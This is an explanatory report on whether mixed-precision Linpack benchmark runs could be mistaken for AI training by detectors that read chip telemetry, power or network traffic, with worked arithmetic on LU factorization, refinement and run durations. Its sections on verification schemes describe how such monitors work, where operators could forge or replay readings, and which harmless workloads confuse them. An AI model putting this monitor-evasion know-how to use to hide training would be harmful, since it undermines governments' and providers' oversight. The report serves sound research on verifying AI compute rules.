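# Mixed-precision Linpack runs as false positives for AI training detection

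## What do training detectors measure, and why could a benchmark run set one off?

A training detector infers, from measurements such as electrical power or network traffic, whether a group of computer chips is training an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Researchers have proposed such detectors so that governments and cloud companies can enforce rules on the largest models without reading anyone's code or data. But a detector measures only the side effects of a computation, and quite different computations can have similar side effects.

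The TOP500 list ranks supercomputers by their performance on High Performance Linpack (HPL), a benchmark that times how long a machine takes to solve a very large system of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic. HPL-MxP, the mixed-precision version, solves the same kind of system but does nearly all the work in the shorter number formats common in AI, then corrects the answer until it reaches 64-bit accuracy. A large run can occupy thousands of accelerators, the specialized chips also used to train AI models, for hours. A monitor designed to detect training might flag such a run even though no model is being trained.

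### Why anyone would need to know

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out an early and detailed plan for verifying rules on large training runs. The most capable models had come from ever larger runs, which used hundreds or thousands of accelerators together for weeks or months. Runs of that size leave traces that a government can find. However, useful and criminal models are trained on the same hardware, and a government that cannot tell them apart may end up restricting both. Shavit compares this with uranium enrichment, where the same types of centrifuge can produce reactor fuel or weapons material and international inspectors check which it is. The rules to be verified include requirements to report large runs, get approval before starting a risky run, and do safety work on the finished model. In the United States, an executive order in force from October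 2023 to January 2025 required developers to report runs above a set amount of computation (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*).

In Shavit's own design, firmware on each chip would occasionally save a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and inspectors would check those copies against the developer's record of the run. These copies would be much more direct evidence than power or traffic readings, but many chips already sold lack the security features the design needs. Most detectors that researchers have since built and tested instead use telemetry, meaning routine hardware measurements that do not reveal the data a chip processes.

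*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers rival states, each of which may hold back only if it can check that the others do too. It covers computation on thousands of chips for several months. A verifier has to confirm that operators describe their declared uses accurately and that no large use goes undeclared, which means accounting for what the chips in known data centers have been doing. Scientific computing complicates that accounting. One option the paper lists is to classify non-AI work as such from the code, the movement of data or the layout of the cluster. Such a classifier would have to identify benchmark runs correctly.

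*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how they divide their computing power between research and serving customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how far the two countries could cooperate on verification.

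### Who would watch, and from where

Cloud providers that rent out accelerators could monitor for training runs. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that these companies already collect much of the necessary information for billing and maintenance. They suggest that the provider list the hardware configurations large enough to train a leading model, ask each customer who wants one what it is for, run an automatic classifier on the resulting workload, and follow up where the classifier's confidence is low. The customer controls the software it runs but not the host machine, so the provider can rely on its own readings.

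An outside verifier, such as a regulator or a treaty body, has a harder job when the company under inspection owns the data center. The operator then controls the software that reports the readings and could forge them, or replay old ones. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that chips would need a protected path for reading the counters, a cryptographic signature on the readings in transit, and a check that nobody has replaced the monitoring program. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, survey functions of this kind, which would let auditors trust a report about a training run without seeing the model. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, instead look for timing and memory signals that remain informative when the verifier trusts neither the machine nor the chip.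 (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the most common type of accelerator.)

A verifier can also bring its own instruments. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around a single GPU's power cable and took 10 million samples a second. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a meter on the power supply to an entire facility and found that two samples a second could be enough to detect training.

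Who does the monitoring matters even for an honest benchmark run, where forgery is not a concern, because it determines how much evidence is available to correct a false positive.

| Where | Signals | How a watcher gets them |
|---|---|---|
| Billing and job records | Type and number of accelerators, hours of use, job name | Provider's or operator's own records |
| Chip, built-in counters | Power, temperature, clock speeds, memory use, activity of the processor; on some systems tensor-unit activity and operations by number format | Software readings, typically once a second |
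| Chip, power cable | Supply current | Clamped probe, up to millions of samples a second |
| Server | Traffic between the chips inside it; power of the whole server | Provider's monitoring tools; electricity meter on the server's supply |
| Network | Volume and pattern of traffic between servers | Provider's monitoring tools, or a tap on the links |
| Building | Total power | Facility meter, a few samples a second or more |

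Rahman and Tajdari's scheme is the lightest of the chip-level schemes. Once a second, it takes nine readings from NVIDIA's standard management library: processor utilization, memory utilization, memory used, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and traffic to and from the host computer. Taking these readings doesn't noticeably slow the running job. Counters that separate operations by number format would be more informative, but Heim and colleagues note that providers seldom collect this detail on individual customers.

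Some clusters already log detailed hardware data routinely. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) describes an academic AI cluster that records GPU and server readings every second and matches them to the job scheduler's records, including job names. An operator with such logs could probably identify a Linpack run by looking up the job or asking the user. But a verifier outside the building has only one curve of power over time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) states that power monitoring alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation or molecular dynamics.

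### What happens in one training step

The leading language models are transformers, a type of neural network that consists mostly of large matrices of weights. Training adjusts the weights slightly at each step.

A training step begins with a forward pass, in which the chips multiply a batch of text by each layer's weight matrices in turn and compare the network's predictions with the words that actually follow. In the backward pass, they work from the last layer to the first to compute the gradient, which shows whether a small change to each weight would raise or lower the error, and how quickly.

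The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. Suppose a layer computes its outputs Y from its inputs X as Y = XW, where W holds the weights, and G is the gradient with respect to Y. The forward pass computes this one product, while the backward pass computes two of the same size: XᵀG, which gives the gradient for the weights, and GWᵀ, which passes the gradient to the previous layer. Training on a given amount of text therefore takes about three times as much arithmetic as inference (running a finished model), which needs only the forward pass.

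In a large run, each group of chips processes a different part of the batch, so the chips must combine their gradients before the model's weights are updated. They commonly do this with an all-reduce, a collective operation (one involving a whole group of processors) that sums the gradients and gives every chip the total. All the chips must wait for the slowest one. The optimizer, the rule that converts gradients into new weights, then updates the model, and the next batch begins. Some runs accumulate gradients over several forward and backward passes before each update, which lengthens the cycle.

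Kimpson and colleagues model large runs as repeating this cycle between 0.5 and 1.5 times a second, drawing more power during the passes and less while the chips exchange gradients. At one step a second, a 30-day run contains about 2.6 million steps. The chips also periodically write a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and the optimizer's state, to storage so that the run can restart after a failure.

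A workload is training if it updates the model's weights. Gargiulo and Kulp found that the optimizer's work stood out most clearly in their current traces, as a quieter stretch with its own spectrum, and they ensured that every training trace contained at least one complete update. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) likewise counts a five-second window as training only if it contains a whole optimizer step. Gargiulo and Kulp put bare matrix multiplication in the non-AI class, even when it uses a low-precision format typical of AI.

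### Where Linpack looks the same

Most of the arithmetic in the forward and backward passes is general matrix-matrix multiplication (GEMM), and modern accelerators have dedicated circuits, called tensor units, for doing it in low precision. HPL-MxP uses the same operation and the same circuits. During elimination, it spends nearly all its time multiplying blocks of one huge matrix spread over all the chips in the run. Each round of elimination needs results from the round before, so the chips have to exchange data and keep roughly in step.

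Heim and colleagues listed what they expected an outside observer to see in a leading training run in 2024: tens of thousands of accelerators, fairly constant use of their processing capacity, communication patterns that depend on how the developer divided up the model, and little internet traffic. A full-system HPL-MxP run on one of the biggest machines fits much of that description. It generates its own matrix, so it needs no outside data, and it keeps the accelerators busy for most of the run. Its communication pattern and duration should differ, since a benchmark ends within hours while a leading training run lasts weeks or months.

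Number format used to be a good reason to expect that detectors would rarely mistake scientific computing for AI training. Heim and colleagues point out that low precision is common in AI and sets it apart from most scientific computing. This distinction holds for ordinary HPL, which uses 64-bit arithmetic, but not for HPL-MxP, which is designed to use lower precision.

Detectors could mistake Linpack for training in different ways. The facility meter of Kimpson and colleagues responds to a persistent rhythm in the power supply. They say that such a rhythm does not establish that the computation is training, and that a non-AI program loop with a cycle like that of training could set the meter off. Whether Linpack has such a cycle depends on its timing. The classifiers in Gargiulo and Kulp and in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* decide whether a trace comes from AI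 and, if so, whether it is training or inference. A Linpack trace mistaken for AI must then be classified as one or the other, and it would cause a false alarm only if it were classified as training.

### Confusers and false-positive rates

A confuser is a harmless workload whose measurements resemble those of the workload a detector is looking for. HPL-MxP is a candidate. Kimpson and colleagues mention another candidate, large batches of inference that run in a regular cycle. On a single GPU, they also measured a slow oscillation that came from the card's own power management. They suggest that a verifier could keep a list of known harmless signals for each facility, as physicists searching for gravitational waves do for instrumental noise.

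When a detector labels such a workload as training, the result is a false positive. The false-positive rate is the share of non-training workloads, or of their time windows, that the detector labels as training:

false-positive rate = false positives ÷ (false positives + correctly cleared non-training cases)

A detector's false positive rate is the share of non-training work that it flags as training. Rahman and Tajdari report a rate of 3.06% for 30-second windows, while catching 98.9% of training windows. If only 100 of 10,000 windows contain training, that detector would catch about 99 of them and also flag about 303 of the other 9,900, so three in four alarms would be false. Heim and colleagues thought that even a 5% error rate might be too high in practice, given the possible consequences of wrongly reporting a customer to a regulator. Requiring stronger evidence before raising an alarm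 lowers the false positive rate, but the detector then misses more training. Rahman and Tajdari expect a cloud provider to prefer fewer false alarms, and a regulator looking for secret training to accept more.

An average false-positive rate can also hide a type of job that the detector always mistakes for training. Suppose the month's 1,000 non-training jobs include two HPL-MxP runs, and the detector flags only those two. Its false-positive rate is 0.2% overall but 100% on HPL-MxP.

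Watching for longer reduces false alarms caused by chance, but it may not prevent one caused by a benchmark run. At a 1% false-alarm rate for each five-minute window, a facility with no large training run would produce about three false alarms a day from its 288 windows. Kimpson and colleagues instead accumulate evidence over many windows before raising an alarm, and their test raised only three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large training run. This works because chance errors in an ordinary facility do not keep adding up in the same direction. But if a benchmark run resembles training in one window, it probably resembles training in the next one too, so the accumulated evidence would wrongly point more strongly to training as the run went on.

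## How does a mixed-precision Linpack run work?

An HPL-MxP run solves a single system of linear equations, Ax = b, where A is an n × n matrix of known numbers, b is a list of n known numbers, and x holds the n unknowns. A low-precision factorization gives a rough answer, and a much smaller stage called refinement then corrects it. The factorization repeats the same few operations thousands of times on a matrix that shrinks a little at every step, so readings from one time window tend to resemble those from the next.

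*HPL and HPL-MxP at Exascale on Aurora* (Goto, Ibeid and colleagues, 2026) describes a November 2024 run on Aurora, a supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. The run used 9,500 of Aurora's 10,624 nodes, which are servers with six GPUs and two CPUs (general-purpose processors) each. It solved for n = 57,693,696 unknowns at 11.64 exaflop/s, or 11.64 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, which implies that it took about three hours. That speed is Aurora's record, but El Capitan led the June 2026 ranking with 16.7 exaflop/s, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts No. 1*.

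Aurora stored the matrix in BF16, a 16-bit format that Google developed for training neural networks. BF16 keeps only two or three significant digits (Kashi, Lu and colleagues, 2024, *Mixed-precision numerics in scientific applications*). Each number takes two bytes, so the matrix took up about 6.7 petabytes, or 6.7 million gigabytes.

### Generating the matrix

*Climbing the Summit and Pushing the Frontier of Mixed Precision Benchmarks* (Lu, Matheson and colleagues) describes code that generates the matrix on Summit and Frontier, two supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. A random-number formula gives the value of any entry from its row and column, so each process (one of many copies of the program running in parallel) can fill in its own part of the matrix without reading a file. The process can also recompute any entry later, so it doesn't need to keep the original matrix in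 64-bit form. For the matrix used on Aurora, a 64-bit copy would take 26.6 petabytes, more than twice the memory attached to the CPUs of all 9,500 nodes.

The matrix is only partly random, because the generator makes the diagonal entries large. Elimination repeatedly divides by these entries, and dividing by a very small number magnifies rounding errors. The rules on the benchmark's website, HPL-AI, set each diagonal entry equal to the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row, which may be too large. Dongarra and Luszczek (2025), in *HPL-MxP Benchmark*, advise against official runs with diagonals scaled up by n, because the other entries can then vanish in low precision and the solution becomes easy to predict without doing most of the computation. They suggest scaling by about √n instead, which would be roughly 7,600 for Aurora's matrix. Some scaling is still necessary.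 When they factorized random matrices without it, and without the row swaps that ordinary HPL uses, the errors were at least 100 times larger and sometimes 100,000 times larger.

The code then cuts the matrix into square blocks and distributes them across a grid of processes. Aurora's blocks were 1,536 numbers on a side, and its grid had 152 × 125 = 19,000 processes. Each node ran two processes, with three GPUs per process. Neighbouring blocks go to different processes in a pattern that repeats across the matrix, so every process still has blocks to work on when only a small corner of the matrix remains.

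### Factorizing a small matrix

LU factorization writes A as the product of a lower-triangular matrix L, with zeros above the diagonal, and an upper-triangular matrix U, with zeros below it. It is a systematic form of the elimination method taught in school. Take two equations whose solution is x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2:

3x₁ + x₂ = 5

x₁ + 4x₂ = 9

Subtracting one third of the first equation from the second removes x₁ from it. Suppose the computer can keep only two significant digits, roughly as in BF16. It stores the multiplier ⅓ as 0.33. The coefficient of x₂ in the second equation becomes 4 − 0.33 = 3.67, which it stores as 3.7. The multiplier goes into L and the remaining coefficients go into U:

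| | L, column 1 | L, column 2 | U, column 1 | U, column 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Row 2 | 0.33 | 1 | 0 | 3.7 |

Multiplying L by U gives rows (3, 1) and (0.99, 4.03), close to the original (3, 1) and (1, 4). Triangular systems are easy to solve because each equation introduces only one new unknown. Solving with L from the top down turns the right-hand side (5, 9) into (5, 7.35). Solving with U from the bottom up then gives x₂ = 7.35 ÷ 3.7 = 1.98649 and x₁ = (5 − 1.98649) ÷ 3 = 1.00450. Both values are within 1% of the exact solution.

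### Factorizing a very large one

A large run does the same thing with blocks in place of single numbers. At each step, the code divides the part of the matrix that it has not yet factorized into four pieces:

| | First N_B columns | Remaining columns |
|---|---|---|
| First N_B rows | A₁₁ | A₁₂ |
| Remaining rows | A₂₁ | A₂₂ |

N_B is the block size, 1,536 on Aurora. The first N_B columns, A₁₁ and A₂₁ together, make up the panel, and A₂₂ is the trailing matrix. As Lu and colleagues set it out, a step goes as follows:

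1. One process factorizes the diagonal block, A₁₁ = L₁₁U₁₁, and sends the factors to the processes in the same row and column of the grid.
2. Those processes solve triangular systems to get the rest of the panel, L₂₁ = A₂₁U₁₁⁻¹, and the matching strip of rows, U₁₂ = L₁₁⁻¹A₁₂. They send the results across the grid.
3. Every process updates its own share of the trailing matrix, replacing A₂₂ with A₂₂ − L₂₁U₁₂.
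4. The updated trailing matrix becomes the matrix for the next step.

The product L₂₁U₁₂ in the third step is a GEMM, as are the products XW, XᵀG and GWᵀ in a training step. In Lu and colleagues' code, the GPUs do the first two steps in 32-bit arithmetic, then convert the results to 16 bits before sending them. The GEMM multiplies these 16-bit numbers and subtracts the products from a matrix held in 32 bits. Other versions divide the precisions differently. For example, Kashi and colleagues list the triangular solves as 16-bit, and Aurora's code keeps the whole matrix in 16 bits.

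If the steps ran strictly in this order, most GPUs would wait while a few processes prepared the next panel. HPL-MxP codes commonly avoid this wait with look-ahead. They update the next panel's columns first, then factorize and send that panel while the GPUs finish the rest of the current GEMM. Aurora's code looks one step ahead. According to Kashi and colleagues, only the chips' arithmetic speed limits the benchmark until the trailing matrix becomes too small for the GEMM to cover the communication time. The boundaries between steps may therefore be faint in a chip's readings for much of the run.

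Some codes further blur the boundaries between steps. *Ascend to Science* (Xue, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes running HPL-MxP on clusters of Huawei's Ascend AI chips, with the GEMMs of several steps merged into one longer stretch of computation.

### How the work shrinks

Let n_k be the side of the trailing matrix at step k. The GEMM multiplies a matrix of n_k × N_B numbers by one of N_B × n_k. The result has n_k² entries, each of which takes N_B multiplications and about as many additions, so

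work at step k ≈ 2·n_k²·N_B

On Aurora, the first step took about 10¹⁹ operations, or a little under a second at the run's average speed. The two triangular solves take about 2·n_k·N_B² operations, fewer than the GEMM by a factor of n_k/N_B, which is about 37,600 at the start of Aurora's run. Over the whole run, the GEMMs account for more than 99.99% of the factorization's arithmetic. Their share of the time is lower because the smaller tasks run less efficiently and other processes may have to wait for them.

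Each step shortens the side of the matrix by N_B, so Aurora's run had 57,693,696 ÷ 1,536 = 37,561 steps. Adding up 2·n_k²·N_B over all the steps is nearly the same as finding the area under the curve 2m² as m goes from 0 to n, and that area is (2/3)n³. Dongarra and Luszczek give the exact count that the benchmark uses. The factorization counts as (2/3)n³ − (1/2)n² operations and the two triangular solves that follow as 2n², so

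total work = (2/3)n³ + (3/2)n²

For a matrix as large as Aurora's, the n² term is less than a ten-millionth of the total.

The same formula shows how fast the matrix shrinks. When a side of length m remains, the work still to do is about (2/3)m³. If the run has completed a fraction f of its work, then (2/3)m³ = (1 − f)·(2/3)n³, and therefore

m = (1 − f)^(1/3) · n

When the side has halved, only (1/2)³ = 1/8 of the work remains, so the run has already done seven-eighths of it.

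| Share of the work done | Side of the remaining matrix, compared with the original | Steps completed on Aurora (of 37,561) | Work in the next step, compared with the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97% | 1,300 | 93% |
| 50% | 79% | 7,700 | 63% |
| 87.5% | 50% | 18,800 | 25% |
| 99% | 22% | 29,500 | 5% |
| 99.9% | 10% | 33,800 | 1% |

Training steps, by contrast, normally stay about the same size as long as the model and batch do. But a detector might need to collect data for some time to pick up the difference. Over the first tenth of the work in Aurora's run, which would have taken roughly 20 minutes, the arithmetic per step fell by only 7%. In a 30-second window, the change would be far too small to stand out.

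A step's share of the arithmetic is only a rough guide to its share of the run time. Goto and colleagues plotted the speed of the Aurora run and found a brief warm-up, a long plateau, and then a gradual decline as communication took up more of each step. The late steps therefore take up somewhat more of the time than of the arithmetic.

The number of steps also depends on the block size, which the operators choose for speed. Larger blocks usually make the GEMM more efficient, but the diagonal block then takes longer to factorize, and other processes may have to wait for it. Lu and colleagues chose blocks of 768 for Summit and 3,072 for Frontier. Their largest Frontier run, on about 40% of the machine, had n = 20,606,976, so it took only 6,708 steps. A detector could not recognize HPL-MxP by looking for one fixed step length.

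### Refining the answer

The low-precision factors give only an approximate solution, x. Refinement improves x using the residual, b − Ax, which measures how far x is from satisfying the original equations. The residual is computed in 64-bit arithmetic and would be zero if x were exact.

In the small example, the first answer was (1.00450, 1.98649). It satisfies the first equation exactly but gives 8.95045 instead of 9 in the second, so the residual is (0, 0.04955). Solving for a correction with the same rounded L and U gives (−0.00446, 0.01339). Adding this to the first answer gives (1.00004, 1.99988), and a second round gives (1.0000004, 1.9999989). Each round makes the error about 111 times smaller, even though the factors are no more accurate, because they only have to estimate the correction, while the residual comes from the exact equations.

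Lu and colleagues use this simple form of refinement. Dongarra and Luszczek recommend a more robust method, GMRES (generalized minimal residual). Simple refinement adds each correction unchanged, while GMRES stores all the previous correction directions and, at every iteration, finds the combination of directions that makes the residual as small as possible. In the small example, the first correction points in exactly the right direction but is 0.9% too short. GMRES would multiply it by 1.0091 and reach (1, 2) in one iteration. In a large system, the error is a mixture of many directions, so GMRES needs more iterations.

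GMRES works much faster with a preconditioner, which is an approximate way of undoing multiplication by A that takes little compute. HPL-MxP uses the low-precision factors L and U as the preconditioner. The code multiplies a vector by A, then solves with L and with U. Since LU is close to A, the result is close to the original vector, and GMRES needs only a few directions to find the answer. Dongarra and Luszczek say that a handful of iterations is usually enough. Without the preconditioner, GMRES needed over 700 iterations on some of the larger test matrices. The benchmark's designers want matrices on which GMRES is slow without a preconditioner, since otherwise a run could skip the compute-heavy factorization and solve the system with GMRES alone.

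Each iteration multiplies a vector by A and performs two triangular solves, which takes about 4n² operations. Even 50 iterations on Aurora's matrix would need only about five millionths as many operations as the factorization. They would take a larger share of the time, because a processor performs only two operations on each matrix entry it reads and because the processes must repeatedly wait for one another. Dongarra and Luszczek warn that this waiting could make refinement relatively long. Lockwood, in *HPL-MxP*, concludes that refinement becomes a negligible part of very large runs, because its work grows with n², while the factorization's grows with n³.

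### The rules for a valid run

A run counts only if its answer passes the same accuracy test as in ordinary HPL. The test is

‖Ax − b‖ ÷ [(‖A‖·‖x‖ + ‖b‖) · n · ε] < 16

The double bars mean the largest absolute value in a list of numbers or, for a matrix, the largest sum of absolute values in any one row. The constant ε is 2⁻⁵³, or about 10⁻¹⁶, the rounding error of 64-bit arithmetic. The 2×2 example would pass after six rounds of simple refinement. The limit loosens as the system size n grows. At Aurora's size, it allows a residual of up to about a ten-millionth of ‖A‖·‖x‖ + ‖b‖.

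Dongarra and Luszczek set out several other conditions:

- A run that needs more than 50 refinement iterations is invalid.
- The low-precision stage must be equivalent to an LU factorization, with an operation count of (2/3)n³ plus terms no larger than n².
- The factorization doesn't need pivoting, the reordering of rows that ordinary HPL requires, because the generator produces a matrix that can do without it.
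- If the code rescales the matrix to fit a narrow number format, the time for this counts towards the result.

The error test confirms that the answer is correct but doesn't measure how much work the machine did to find it. For that, the benchmark relies on its requirement to use LU factorization. Anyone who submits a result to HPL-AI is also expected to explain their algorithm in detail. An operator with an official result should therefore have a written account of what the machine was doing, which can help correct a false positive.

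The reported speed is the standard operation count divided by the time to solution. Aurora's 11.64 exaflop/s therefore measures how quickly it solved the problem, using mostly low-precision operations. Lockwood objects that this scoring mainly rewards fast tensor units. Halving the number of bits in the GEMM roughly doubles the score for the same answer. The rules now require at least 16 bits, after some entrants submitted 8-bit results.

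### How ordinary HPL differs

Ordinary HPL also factorizes one large matrix block by block and spends most of its time on GEMM. *Optimizing High-Performance Linpack for Exascale Accelerated Architectures* (2023), which covers the code behind Frontier's first TOP500 win, describes the same sequence of factorizing a panel, broadcasting it and updating the trailing matrix. But HPL uses 64-bit arithmetic throughout, so it needs no refinement stage to recover lost accuracy. Its matrix also isn't guaranteed to have a large diagonal, so HPL has to use pivoting.

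A small system shows why:

0.001x₁ + x₂ = 1

x₁ + x₂ = 2

The solution is very close to x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1. To remove x₁ from the second equation, a computer would subtract 1,000 times the first. The coefficient of x₂ becomes 1 − 1,000 = −999, and the right-hand side becomes 2 − 1,000 = −998. With two significant digits, both round to −1,000. That gives x₂ = 1, and the first equation then gives x₁ = 0 instead of about 1. If the computer swaps the two equations first, the multiplier is 0.001 instead of 1,000, and the rounded answer is x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1.

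Partial pivoting makes such a swap wherever one is needed. For each column, HPL searches for the largest remaining entry and moves its row up to the diagonal. On a large machine, the rows are spread over many nodes, so the search and the swaps add communication that HPL-MxP avoids. Goto and colleagues timed each part of an HPL run on 9,234 of Aurora's nodes. GEMM took the most time early on, but once the trailing matrix had shrunk enough, row swaps took longer.

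That HPL run had 28,773,888 unknowns, almost exactly half as many as the HPL-MxP run. Its matrix had a quarter as many entries, each four times as large, so the two matrices used nearly the same amount of memory. The HPL run used smaller blocks, 384 on a side, and reached 1.012 exaflop/s. Aurora's reported speed on HPL-MxP was 11.5 times as high.

### Which processors do the work

On all of these machines, the accelerators do the GEMMs and the CPUs do the refinement. The smaller tasks in between vary.

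| Part of the run | Summit and Frontier | Aurora | Ascend clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal blocks and triangular solves | GPUs, in 32-bit | CPUs | CPUs invert the triangular blocks in 64-bit; accelerators multiply by the inverses |
| Updating the trailing matrix | GPUs, with 16-bit inputs and a 32-bit result | GPUs, with a matrix stored in BF16 | Accelerators, with 16-bit inputs and 32-bit sums |
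| Refinement | CPUs, mostly in 64-bit | CPUs, in 64-bit | CPUs, in 64-bit |

In their more detailed account of the Aurora run, Goto and colleagues say the CPUs factorized the panels and solved the triangular systems, with help from built-in circuits for low-precision matrix multiplication. Using these circuits was the clearest change between an earlier run at 10.6 exaflop/s and the record. In another passage, they attribute the whole low-precision factorization to the GPUs, which is almost true by operation count because the GEMMs make up nearly all of it.

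How a run divides work between CPUs and GPUs affects what a monitor would record. Lu and colleagues' code copies the matrix to the GPUs at the start and back to the CPUs only when the factorization is complete, while Aurora's code moves panels between GPUs and CPUs at every step. Traffic between the GPU and its host computer is one of the nine things Rahman and Tajdari's detector measures, so the same benchmark could produce quite different readings on the two machines. On both, the GPUs should have little to do near the end of a run, when the CPUs take over for refinement.

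## How big and how long is such a run beside a training run?

Aurora's record HPL-MxP run did roughly as much arithmetic as training a small language model, but it finished in about three hours instead of several weeks. Ordinary HPL runs on the largest machines do less arithmetic and take 1.5 to 5 hours. On a mid-sized AI cluster, an HPL run can finish in minutes.

### Working out size and length

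The TOP500 list does not give run times, but its data file, by Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues (2026), gives the number of unknowns, n, and the speed of each machine's HPL run. These are enough to work out the rest, because the work is almost exactly (2/3)n³ operations. The same steps apply to Aurora's HPL-MxP run:

work = (2/3) × (5.769 × 10⁷)³ ≈ 1.28 × 10²³ operations

duration = 1.28 × 10²³ ÷ (11.64 × 10¹⁸ per second) ≈ 11,000 seconds, or 3.1 hours

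If the file also includes the power draw, multiplying it by the duration gives the energy used. LineShine, the Shenzhen machine that has led the list since June 2026, drew 42.2 megawatts for about 4.5 hours, using about 190 megawatt-hours (MWh).

| Run | n (millions) | Speed (exaflop/s) | Operations | Duration | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora, HPL-MxP | 57.7 | 11.64 | 1.28 × 10²³ | 3.1 hours | no power figure |
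| LineShine, HPL | 37.6 | 2.198 | 3.6 × 10²² | 4.5 hours | 190 MWh |
| Aurora, HPL | 28.8 | 1.012 | 1.6 × 10²² | 4.4 hours | 169 MWh |
| Frontier, HPL | 24.8 | 1.353 | 1.02 × 10²² | 2.1 hours | 52 MWh |
| El Capitan, HPL | 24.8 | 1.809 | 1.01 × 10²² | 1.6 hours | 46 MWh |
| JUPITER Booster, HPL | 22.5 | 1.000 | 7.6 × 10²¹ | 2.1 hours | 33 MWh |
| Fugaku, HPL | 21.3 | 0.442 | 6.4 × 10²¹ | 4.0 hours | 121 MWh |

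The HPL figures come from the June 2026 list but still describe the largest machines, since the top ten did not change in the November edition (TOP500, 2026). If Aurora drew as much power during HPL-MxP as during HPL, its mixed-precision run used about 118 MWh.

These durations cover only the timed solution, so a monitor would probably record a somewhat longer episode. Goto and colleagues, for example, describe communication tests run before large jobs on Aurora to find slow nodes and unstable links.

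### Smaller machines

Further down the list, a run's length has little to do with the machine's rank. Speeds are in petaflop/s (10¹⁵ operations a second).

| Rank | Machine | Processors | n (millions) | Speed (petaflop/s) | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Eagle, Microsoft | NVIDIA H100 GPUs | 11.8 | 561 | 33 minutes |
| 21 | CHIE-4, SoftBank | NVIDIA B200 GPUs | 9.8 | 135 | 77 minutes |
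| 94 | CEA-HF, French atomic energy commission | CPUs only | 12.2 | 23.2 | 14.3 hours |
| 95 | Sovereign AI Factory, TELUS | NVIDIA H200 GPUs | 2.9 | 22.7 | 11 minutes |
| 100 | Mercury, DeepL | NVIDIA H100 GPUs | 2.1 | 21.9 | 5 minutes |
| 250 | Karolina, GPU partition | NVIDIA A100 GPUs | 1.7 | 6.8 | 8 minutes |
| 494 | Arka AI/ML, Indian Institute of Tropical Meteorology | NVIDIA H100 GPUs | 0.7 | 2.7 | 81 seconds |
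| 500 | NO2, an unnamed software company | CPUs only | 5.0 | 2.7 | 8.5 hours |

CEA-HF and the TELUS cluster are next to each other on the list and have almost the same speed, but one run took about 75 times as long as the other. The longest runs in this table were on machines without accelerators, which a monitor looking for large AI training would have less reason to watch. All of the runs on GPU clusters ended within an hour and a half.

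### Why a run cannot go on for weeks

A training run can continue for as long as its developer has data and money. A Linpack run ends when it has factorized its matrix, and the matrix has to fit in the machine's memory. If each entry takes b bytes and the machine has M bytes available, then b·n² can be at most M, so the largest possible n is √(M/b). At a speed of R operations a second, the longest run therefore takes

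T = (2/3) · (M/b)^(3/2) ÷ R

Aurora's two benchmark runs help check whether memory is the limit. The HPL-MxP matrix took up 6.66 petabytes, or 117 gigabytes per GPU across 57,000 GPUs. The HPL matrix took up 6.62 petabytes on slightly fewer nodes, or 120 gigabytes per GPU. Goto and colleagues say they chose n to fill the available memory.

The formula also explains the gap in run time between CEA-HF and the TELUS cluster. CEA-HF's matrix took up 1.18 petabytes, about 18 times as much as the TELUS matrix, which took up about 65 terabytes. Raising 18 to the power 3/2 gives about 77, which is close to the ratio between the two run times. GPUs calculate very quickly for the amount of memory they have, so they get through the largest matrix they can hold in a short time.

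The longest possible run grows slowly with the size of the machine. Doubling the number of nodes doubles both M and R, which makes the longest run 41% longer (a factor of √2). A machine built from the same parts as Aurora would have to be about 62 times its size for one HPL-MxP run to last a full day. An operator could instead lengthen the run by using the memory attached to the CPUs. Aurora has 1,152 gigabytes of it per node, and a 16-bit matrix that filled all of it would take 6.4 hours at the record speed. The run would probably be slower than that, since the GPUs would have to keep fetching parts of the matrix from outside their own memory.

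Operators also have a practical reason to avoid longer runs. Goto and colleagues warn that a single fault can end the whole job, and that faults become more likely when thousands of nodes work together for hours. Training runs face the same risk, but they can restart from their latest checkpoint.

### Estimates for other mixed-precision runs

TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) gives the HPL-MxP speeds of ten machines but not the size, n, of the linear systems they solved. We can estimate it roughly if we assume each machine filled the same amount of memory in HPL and HPL-MxP. Storing the matrix entries in 16 bits instead of 64 would then double n and increase the work eightfold. Some codes, like the one Lu and colleagues used on Summit and Frontier, keep the matrix in 32 bits during the factorization, so n would grow by a factor of √2 and the work by a factor of 2.8.

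| Machine | HPL-MxP speed (exaflop/s) | Estimate with a 32-bit matrix | Estimate with a 16-bit matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | 16.7 | 2.9 × 10²² operations, 29 minutes | 8.1 × 10²² operations, 1.3 hours |
| Frontier | 11.4 | 2.9 × 10²² operations, 42 minutes | 8.2 × 10²² operations, 2.0 hours |
| LineShine | 7.92 | 1.0 × 10²³ operations, 3.5 hours | 2.8 × 10²³ operations, 10 hours |
| JUPITER Booster | 7.92 | 2.2 × 10²² operations, 45 minutes | 6.1 × 10²² operations, 2.1 hours |
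| CHIE-4 | 3.3 | 1.8 × 10²¹ operations, 9 minutes | 5.0 × 10²¹ operations, 25 minutes |

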